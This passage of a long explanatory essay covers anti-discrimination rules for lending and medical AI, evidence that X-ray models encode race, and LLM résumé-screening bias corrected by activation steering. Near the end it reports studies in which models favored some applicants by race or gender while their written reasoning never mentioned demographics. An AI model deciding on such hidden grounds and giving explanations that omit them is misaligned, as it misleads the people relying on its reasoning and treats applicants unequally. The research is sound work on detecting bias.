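These findings are evidence against the idea that racial disparities in blind models come mostly from inferring race, at least in US mortgages. They are compatible with Gillis's high AUC scores. Loan variables can predict race even when inferring race would add little to a model's predictions, because the same variables already predict default. A lender with years of purchase records might get different results.

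The findings also do not support lists of forbidden variables. Deleting race does not change a model's estimate of how debt affects default, and deleting the variables most correlated with race changes it only by discarding information that may be legitimate. Someone who objects only to the use of race may accept a disparity that comes from the model's flexibility, but if the objection is to the disparity itself, a list that targets race and its proxies does not address that flexibility, which is the main cause.

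### Allowing only approved variables

Prince and Schwarcz propose reversing the usual rule for insurers, so that a company may use only variables on an approved list. This answers their own objection to bans, because an obscure proxy stays excluded until someone has considered it. As Gillis reports, they also suggest requiring companies to convince regulators that each variable has a causal connection to the outcome. They recognize the tradeoff with efficiency, and argue that if society rejects such measures for that reason, it should acknowledge that it is sacrificing the goals of anti-discrimination law.

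Whoever draws up the list, whether a regulator or the lender's own staff, needs a criterion beyond whether a variable predicts default, because the training algorithm can judge that better than a person can. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues offer a stricter criterion, which they call the input accountability test. As Gillis describes it, they split each variable into what it reveals about the target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder, which they treat as noise. If the noise correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender may not use the variable.

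This test detects the problem in the college example, which a ban on using race does not. Suppose a researcher could measure ability directly. Among people of high ability, every white applicant attended college but only half of the minority applicants did. The part of college attendance that ability does not explain correlates with race, so college attendance fails the test. Once the lender drops it, everyone gets a score of 10 percent and the gap disappears. But the lender can no longer tell safe borrowers from risky ones, and the 25 minority graduates whose true risk is 5 percent lose their better scores along with the white graduates.

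Gillis argues that the test is too strict. Even the variables lenders have traditionally used would probably fail it, and lenders might then have to stop adjusting prices to the borrower altogether. The test is also too lenient in another respect, because it examines each variable separately. In the previous section's two-input example, neither input correlates with default or with the group, so both would pass, even though together they identify the group exactly.

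In an earlier article, Bartlett and colleagues proposed starting from an economic model of how people repay loans, in which the money available for repayment depends on a borrower's debts, cost of borrowing, income, wealth and regular expenses. A variable that correlates with a protected characteristic is permitted only to the extent that it relates to one of these. The later test is stricter, because even a variable that belongs in the economic model fails if its noise correlates with race.

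Gillis replies that lenders rarely observe some of these quantities, such as a borrower's wealth, and have to infer them from other data. Someone must then decide which data are close enough to wealth to count, and human intuition is unreliable when there are hundreds of correlated variables.

The economic model may also be incomplete. Research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, because they care about their reputation. The model does not include reputation. Gillis is most concerned about omissions that matter more for some groups than for others. For example, if a minority community had a stronger social norm against foreclosure, a list that left out signs of that norm would make that community's borrowers look riskier than they are.

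A regulator could avoid these judgments by approving only the traditional variables, such as income and credit scores. Such a list is easy to enforce, but it does not remove information about race. Most of the loan variables that predicted race in the Boston data were traditional ones.

Restricting the list also makes predictions worse. Gillis compared a random forest that used every variable except race with one limited to a few traditional variables, such as income, debt relative to income and loan characteristics. The first had the higher AUC. The defaults in this comparison were generated by a formula with about 50 characteristics, so a model that used only a few of them was bound to lose some accuracy. The result illustrates the loss of accuracy but does not show how large it would be for a real lender.

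Evidence from real borrowers suggests that minority applicants could bear much of that harm. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate at predicting later default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. The study included unsuccessful applicants by checking whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A less accurate score makes safe borrowers in these groups harder for lenders to recognize, and a list built around such scores preserves the problem.

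Many people have no credit score. According to US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau figures that Gillis cites, 11 percent of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3 percent had records that a commercial scoring model could not score. Black and Hispanic consumers were more likely than white consumers to lack a score. A lender that may use only traditional variables has little basis for offering a loan to people without scores.

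Newer data can help some of these people. The bureau reported in 2019 that one lender's model, which used such data with machine learning, approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16 percent less on average for approved loans. Gillis also cites research on a furniture website, where details such as a customer's device and operating system predicted default slightly better than credit bureau scores, and the two together predicted it better than either alone.

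These drawbacks count more against a list of traditional variables than against approved lists in general. A regulator could also approve records of rent payments, which credit scores have often ignored and which Gillis notes are more common among minority borrowers. That would help people who pay their rent on time but have never had a mortgage. But each added variable gives the model more information about who the borrower is.

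## What discrimination law asks about inputs and about results

Discrimination law in the United States has long included checks on both inputs and results. A disparate treatment claim concerns the reason for a decision, so a lender can partly answer it by showing that it deleted the race column from its data. That deletion is no defense to a disparate impact claim, which challenges the results of a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

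### The effects test in US credit law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex and marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Act's ban does not mention effects, but a Senate report on the 1976 version said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The report cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the jobs. In 1977, relying on such reports, the Federal Reserve Board wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B, which implements the Act.

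Under the official commentary, a lender's practice could break the law if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. That defense failed if another practice with a less unequal effect could reasonably have met the need just as well.

A regulator could apply this test to a learned model without examining its internal workings. Suppose a lender uses a model that is not given applicants' sex, and ends up charging women more than men. The regulator would compare the prices, and the lender would show that the model predicts default well. They would then argue over whether an equally accurate model would have produced a smaller gap.

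The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, ended the effects test with a rule published on April 22, 2026, and in force since July 21. The amended regulation states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies." The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases this change mainly on the statute's wording. Employment law forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court has read both phrases as references to consequences. The credit statute has no such phrase. It forbids discriminating "on the basis of" a characteristic, and the CFPB concludes that a committee report cannot add what the text leaves out.

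Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replied that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that the credit statute has nothing similar. Critics also noted that the credit statute bases punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intention comes in degrees, and that even recklessness is a form of it.

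The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims over credit. Two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does, and two others have said so without analyzing its text. A higher court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. The CFPB accepts that courts have the final say on what the Act means, so a judge could still rule that it allows these claims.

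### Intentional proxies

The new commentary still forbids disparate treatment, including the use of some proxies. A neutral criterion is illegal if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A bank that chooses zip codes to keep out Black applicants remains liable. But if a lender's model reconstructs race from purchase records, the lender is probably no longer liable as long as nobody designed or wanted the learned feature.

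The case is harder if the lender discovers the feature and keeps the model anyway. In a 1979 constitutional case about a veterans' hiring preference that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker discriminates on purpose only if it acts because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that standard to credit, a lender that keeps the model for its accuracy could argue that it acted in spite of the effect. Lenders would still have some reason not to investigate, since a record of what they knew could help a plaintiff argue intent.

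Several commenters warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB responded that proxies and pretexts remain illegal, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. It added that Congress had in any case chosen to limit liability. These responses do not explain how an applicant would prove what a lender intended by a feature that its engineers never specified. When commenters asked what statistical evidence would be enough, the CFPB left that question to the courts.

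In 2026, the CFPB also deleted a warning from its commentary on credit scoring that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test. The commentary still says that a scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age, and may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. It adds that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment." That reassurance suits a hand-built scorecard much better than a model that can infer the excluded characteristics, and a lender that relied on it for such a model could be falsely reassured.

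### Where results still count

Home loans are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its regulation on how to prove such claims. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), HUD does not call the claims invalid and leaves their scope to the courts. Borrowers could still bring these claims if the regulation were deleted, but the standard of proof would be less certain.

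Most car loans, credit cards and business loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act. A borrower who wants to challenge the results of a model that prices such credit now depends largely on state law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers employment, housing and home lending, among other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that, according to the complaint, state officials have named credit history and minimum income as practices the rule covers and have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.

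Other federal agencies have also withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. An April 2025 executive order directed them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for programs that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Federal Trade Commission withdrew from enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

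Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and another nonprofit filed the earlier one in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, before the rule took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes their co-plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, as companies that sell statistical analysis and software. Lenders that no longer fear disparate-impact claims have less reason to buy such services. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority.

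The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The suit also challenges the rule's new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organization representing the plaintiffs.

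### A health-care rule that searches for inputs

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI systems that help clinicians decide on treatment. Hospitals and other providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they identify, they must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

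Providers had to begin meeting these duties by May 1, 2025. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions that October but left the provision on decision tools in place.

Under this regulation, a protected characteristic among the inputs is a warning sign, but the tool may still be lawful. That makes sense in medicine, where age and sex often matter to a diagnosis. Checking the inputs can also identify tools that have done harm. For example, anyone who reads the formula that hospitals long used to estimate kidney function can see a race term, which raised the estimates for patients recorded as Black and could delay their referral for a transplant.

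The same search misses a tool that discriminates without such a term. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to the patients a model predicts will cost the most. If Black patients have received less treatment than white patients with the same illnesses, their past costs are lower, and the model will rank them as less in need even though no input measures race. A model that can identify a patient's race from a scan raises a similar difficulty.

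The regulation's general ban still covers such tools. How far it covers unintended unequal results is uncertain, because Section 1557 takes its protected characteristics from older civil rights laws. For race, that law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2001 does not itself authorize disparate-impact claims.

### European law on sex and inferred traits

The European Union adopted a strict input rule for insurance in 2011. A 2004 directive had barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states exempt insurers with sound statistics showing that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 21, 2012, because an exemption with no end date conflicted with the directive's goal of equal treatment. Insurers in the EU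 therefore cannot charge men and women different prices because of their sex, even if the difference in risk is real.

The European Commission then issued guidelines on proxies. Insurers may use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men drive more powerful cars, but may not base the price on the driver's height or weight.

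This distinction works for a short list of factors, but a factor it allows can still carry information about sex. Smoking is a health risk in its own right, yet in Lindholm and colleagues' example most of its apparent effect came from its link with sex. The directive partly addresses this with a separate ban on indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact. The ban applies to a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

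EU data protection law can cover data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data "revealing" ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, as well as data about health or sexual orientation. These special categories do not include sex or age. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner can fall under the restriction, because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines can count as health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and is only probably for the customer.

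A rule of this kind covers what the data reveal, so deleting a column labeled "health" does not satisfy it. But if the rule covers everything a powerful model could deduce, it covers almost any large collection of purchases or messages. The Court's cases concerned deductions a person could state and check. It remains unsettled how they apply to a learned feature that tracks health but that nobody has examined or named.

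### The case for judging reasons

Some people defend the shift away from results on principle. Lawyers call their position anti-classification, since it holds that the law should stop decision-makers from classifying people by race or similar traits. The argument has four premises:

1. Discrimination is wrong because of the reason for a decision, namely that someone treated a person worse because of a protected characteristic.
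2. Groups can fare differently under a policy that nobody adopted for such a reason and that applies to everyone alike.
3. A test of results makes firms liable for policies of that kind.
4. The surest way for firms to avoid liability is to even out the results, which requires them to take the characteristic into account.

If all four hold, a test of results pushes firms to commit the wrong that the law exists to prevent. The only legal test should then be whether the characteristic was a reason for the decision. The CFPB makes most of this argument and quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that disparate-impact rules put "a racial thumb on the scales." The mortgage bankers make this argument against New Jersey.

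The premise about reasons is a moral claim, and *Griggs* rests on a different one, that an unnecessary barrier keeping Black workers out of good jobs is unjust whatever the employer's reasons. Even someone who accepts the premise may want to examine results, because people conceal their motives and may not know them. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court gave this as one reason for allowing disparate-impact claims.

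Under the old effects test, a lender could defend a policy by showing a business need, so the claim that firms become liable for innocent policies is too broad. How much this defense protects lenders depends on the details of the test. Romero reports the mortgage bankers' claim that New Jersey has removed important limits. They say a complainant may rely on national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. The complainant also need not propose a less discriminatory alternative, since the lender must prove that none existed. If they are right, lenders in New Jersey are under more pressure to balance their results. That is a reason to draw the test more carefully, but it doesn't count against every test of results.

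Whether disparate-impact liability pushes lenders toward racial quotas is partly a question of fact. Opponents of the federal rule objected that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing its results by race. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because approving one borrower does not require refusing another. The CFPB answered that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims must analyze their policies by race and may then change unintended outcomes.

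A lender can take race into account in different ways. It could add points to the score of every minority applicant, which treats individuals differently because of their race. It could also compare two equally accurate models before using either, choose the one with the smaller racial gap, and then score everyone with the same formula. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, supports distinguishing between these approaches. The Court held that New Haven broke the law when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, but the majority added that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to people of all races.

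Strict defenders of anti-classification can reply that race still influenced the choice of model. The question is then whether considering race when choosing a rule for everyone is the same wrong as considering it when judging one person. If it is not, the quota argument is weak against lenders who test their models before using them.

### What counts as a model's reason

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it supports only a ban on using the characteristic as a reason. Defending a list of forbidden inputs also requires assuming that keeping the characteristic out of the inputs prevents its use as a reason. That assumption is roughly true of a hiring panel that listens to musicians behind a screen, but it can be false for a learned model.

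A loan officer who guessed an applicant's race from a surname and raised the interest rate because of it would be guilty of disparate treatment, even if no form recorded race. The blind model in the earlier example did something similar. It scored applicants differently only because some were more likely to belong to group B. Anyone who condemns the loan officer's guess but accepts the model's calculation has to explain the difference.

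One answer is that only people have reasons. The lender wanted accurate predictions and the model has no motives, so nobody acted because of race. This answer is consistent and fits the CFPB's requirement of intention. But it permits a lender to do with a model what the lender may not let an employee do by hand, and the applicant pays the same higher price either way.

Alternatively, the reason for a model's decision could be whatever quantity inside it changed the output. Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy, which picks out such quantities, would then work. But someone would have to decide how closely a quantity must track race to count as a proxy for it. A very strict threshold would allow many harmful features, while a loose one would rule out ordinary financial information.

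A list of inputs is not decisive under either answer. An investigator needs evidence of what the lender's staff wanted and knew if reasons belong only to people, and has to examine the model or its behavior if reasons lie in the computation. Anti-classification is therefore a reason to care about how a model reaches its decisions, and it gives little support to regulators who check only the list of inputs.

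### Testing for a trait that nobody may record

Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The ban protects applicants from lenders who would misuse the answers, but it also prevents honest lenders from directly comparing how they treat different groups.

Mortgages are the main exception, because federal rules require lenders to record such traits for monitoring. Results are therefore easiest to test in mortgage lending, where federal disparate-impact claims are still available. For most car loans and credit cards, the lender usually has no record of race, and applicants can no longer bring a federal claim based on results alone. Small-business lending is due to become easier to study after January 1, 2028, the CFPB's deadline for lenders to comply with its data-collection rule.

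A lender without records of race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two groups are equally large and that group B makes up 60 percent of people with a certain surname and 80 percent of people in a certain neighborhood. The odds that a person belongs to B are 1.5 to 1 given the surname and 4 to 1 given the neighborhood. If the two clues are independent within each group, the odds multiply to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. An auditor who uses such estimates to check whether a model treats the groups differently is making the same kind of inference that a model that isn't given race can make implicitly.

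Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using this method, because other federal and state laws still require them to monitor their results. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over those other laws.

Regulation B lets a lender collect protected traits for a "self-test" if it does not use them to evaluate applicants. But the regulation defines a self-test as a check on compliance with the credit statute. Now that the CFPB says the statute does not prohibit unequal effects, a lender's lawyers could reasonably doubt that a study of unequal results still qualifies.

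The EU has dealt with the conflict more directly. Its AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems that score people's credit. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to providers of other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems.

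A European bank that is allowed to process data on its customers' ethnicity but has never collected it still has to ask them, or guess. The permission covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, which matters because methods such as discrimination-free pricing need to know the group of at least some past customers. Under Regulation B, by contrast, a lender that finds a problem through a self-test is still not allowed to consider the protected data when it evaluates applicants, and it is unclear whether training a corrected model on those data would break that rule.

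## Features that models learn from images and text

A lender can delete the race column from a spreadsheet, but chest X-rays and résumés have no such column. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values, and a résumé is a string of words. Any information they contain about race is spread over pixels or phrases that the model also needs for its task.

Debates about such models often confuse three claims. A trait is predictable if someone can train a model to recognize it from the input. It is encoded if someone can read it from the internal activity of a model trained for another task, such as detecting pneumonia. It is used if it changes that model's output. A model must encode a trait to use it, but an encoded trait may have no effect on the output.

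### Recognizing race in a scan

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to do it, using self-reported race as the correct answer. They mainly used chest X-rays from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and an Emory University collection, each with more than 220,000 images. The networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and stayed above 0.9 on patients from a different collection. Networks trained on mammograms reached 0.81, and those trained on chest CT reached up to 0.96.

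The networks might have been picking up ordinary physical differences between groups, so the researchers tested several of these separately. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density predicted it with 0.54, and the patient's diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove bone, although some bone may have remained.

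Damaging the images did little to hide race. When a filter removed the coarse shapes, radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network trained on such pictures still predicted race well. Predictions were still better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study that identified race from a histogram, which records how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are.

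These results show that a rule against using race as an input is almost impossible to apply to scans. A hospital that searches its tools for input variables that measure race, as the Section 1557 regulation requires, will find none in a chest X-ray model. Degrading the images enough to hide race would probably make them useless for diagnosis.

Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race, but their experiments don't support that claim. They deliberately trained networks to predict race, and they relied on earlier studies for evidence that diagnostic models work better for some racial groups than others. Neither finding shows that a diagnostic model's errors come from recognizing race.

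### What a probe can detect

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small model trained on the internal activity of a larger one. For example, they train a network to detect disease, freeze its weights, and replace its final layer with a new one trained to predict a patient trait such as race. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) did this with a disease model that had not been trained to recognize these traits. The probe reached AUCs of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race.

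Such numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the same probe on four networks. They had trained two to detect disease, one on all patients and one only on White patients. The third had learned to classify ordinary photographs, and the fourth was untrained, with random weights. The table gives the probe's AUC for recognizing each racial group in CheXpert.

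| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to identify race in one. The probe could do so because the network's internal activity preserved enough of the image. A network can therefore encode a trait without having learned it as a feature, since training need not have rewarded the network for computing it. Foundation models, which are large models built for reuse in many medical tasks, may be different. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that earlier work found stronger encoding of race in a foundation model than in a model for a single disease.

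A probe also can't show that a network uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a network's last internal layer contains two numbers, *a* and *b*. The network's disease score is *a* + *b*, while *a* − *b* is positive for one racial group and negative for the other. A probe will recover race perfectly from the difference. But raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1 changes the difference without changing the disease score, so the network doesn't use race. If the score were 2*a* + *b* instead, the same change would raise it by 1.

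### Does the diagnosis depend on race?

Glocker and colleagues tested in two ways whether their model used information about race. They first asked how much of the inequality in the results came from the makeup of the test set. They set the model's cutoff so that it wrongly labeled 20 percent of sick patients' scans "no finding" overall. The rate for Black patients was 23 percent in CheXpert and 25 percent in MIMIC-CXR. But Black patients in these collections were younger on average and had different rates of disease. When the researchers drew new test sets that balanced race, age and disease, the rates fell to 20 and 21 percent.

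A disparity remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Among patients who had it in the balanced CheXpert test, the model detected it in 72 percent of Black patients, 78 percent of White patients and 80 percent of Asian patients.

They then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. The extra labels didn't improve its detection of disease, and its internal activity mostly varied along different directions for race than for disease. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race. But they warned that plots of internal activity can miss weak connections, and some of their statistical tests did link race to the score for pleural effusion.

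A more direct test is to remove a characteristic and measure how much performance drops. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays from one hospital, six image models and 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they used linear regression to estimate how much it shifted each of a model's internal numbers, then subtracted that shift. They trained a new classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUC fell, averaged over ten findings such as an enlarged heart.

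| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to detect and by far the most useful. Across all the characteristics, the strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half the variation in the losses. This fits the claim that training rewards a model for recovering information only when it helps with the task.

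The small loss from removing race indicates that race added little to accuracy, but it doesn't show that the original classifier ignored race. The researchers retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the missing information with other features that correlate with race.

Removing race did not make the models' performance more equal across racial groups either. The gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it. Removing information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, both of which correlate with race, widened the gap to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look on a scan, with some random error from the smaller groups. A rule that made developers strip race from a model's internal activity could produce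 the same false assurance as a rule about inputs.

Finding that a model encodes demographic information does not establish that the encoding causes harm. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists had. The model also encoded more demographic information than radiologists could recognize. The encoding may not explain the missed diagnoses, though. When Kim and colleagues removed race from CheXzero, the main model in that study, its AUC fell by only 0.0013, while the gap between racial groups was 0.059.

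There is better evidence that models use age. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied a method called LEACE, which adjusts a model's internal activity so that demographic groups have the same average. No linear probe can then tell the groups apart in the data used for the adjustment. The researchers erased sex, race and age together from two models and measured how often the resulting classifiers called sick patients healthy. Before erasure, both classifiers made this mistake more often for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points in one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 in the other.

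After erasure, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the first model, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. In the second model, the gap barely changed. The classifier in the first model missed disease in the oldest patients slightly less often than in the largest group before erasure, and slightly more often afterward.

A classifier that treats youth as a sign of health will overlook some sick young people, which would explain why erasing age helped them. Kim and colleagues had removed age along with the two heart conditions and found that the age gap did not narrow. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. If a model lowers the disease scores of all young patients by the same amount, their order relative to each other stays the same, so their AUC doesn't change, but more of the sick ones fall below a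 cutoff that applies to everyone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also finds such differences at the shared cutoff.

### Résumés and job offers

Some text reveals little about the person it describes. Pathology reports, for example, describe tissue and don't explicitly state a patient's race. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that uses these reports to classify a cancer's site. The features that predicted the site overlapped little with those that predicted race. Removing the overlapping features changed the model's accuracy scores for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points.

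A résumé describes a person and contains many more clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which applicants to interview, using 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, whose weights anyone can download.

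With a bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was less than 2 percentage points in the open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the main experiments, differences by race or gender reached 12 points and always favored Black over White applicants and women over men.

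Nobody could have predicted these gaps from the wording of the prompts. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, and telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. The gap persisted without the phrases about diversity in one company's description, which the researchers had suspected were the cause.

Part of any such result could come from a model's instability under small edits. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that rank résumés against a job posting. Changing the name to suggest another race or gender pushed nearly half of the top five résumés out of the top five, but trivial edits, such as a few typos or missing line breaks, sometimes had effects of similar size. Such instability should help and hurt each group about equally, so it cannot easily explain why every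 model that Karvonen and Marks found to be biased favored the same groups.

A law requiring employers to tell a model not to discriminate would be an input rule, and all of these prompts would have satisfied it. Another input rule could require employers to remove applicants' names. Karvonen and Marks also tested this, using anonymous résumés that listed membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. In this test and one with highly selective hiring, the gaps reached 7.6 points.

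An employer who read the models' explanations would not have noticed that names affected the decisions. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned demographics.

Later work confirms the pattern with one exception. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for characteristics that change a model's decisions but that it rarely cites as a reason. In hiring, the search found effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points, again in favor of women and of applicants with names associated with Black Americans. The exception among the seven models was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentioned demographic clues. Written reasoning can therefore reveal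 a bias in some models, but reasoning that doesn't mention a bias is poor evidence that the model has none. All the models in both studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Moving internal activity to a midpoint

Because instructions in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity. For each word or part of a word, each layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and Karvonen and Marks's correction moves the point along a line along which the groups differ.

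The researchers first found the line. They ran each model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in versions that differed only in the person's race or gender. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each group, which gives two points, *r*₊ and *r*₋. They subtracted one from the other and divided each component by its standard deviation, σ, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate. Scaling the result to a length of 1 gives the direction *u*:

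$$w=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+0.0001},\qquad u=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. The position of any activation *v* along this direction is the product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩, and the neutral point *b* lies halfway between the positions of the two group averages:

$$b=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

While the model screens a résumé, the correction moves every activation to the neutral point and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged:

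$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

For example, if the group averages lie at 6 and 2, the neutral point is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 3 both move to 4, so their position along this line no longer distinguishes them. The researchers did this for race and gender at once, in every layer. They chose the midpoint because a simpler version, which moved every activation to zero, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

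The correction reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios unrelated to colleges. In settings without bias, the models' overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percent.

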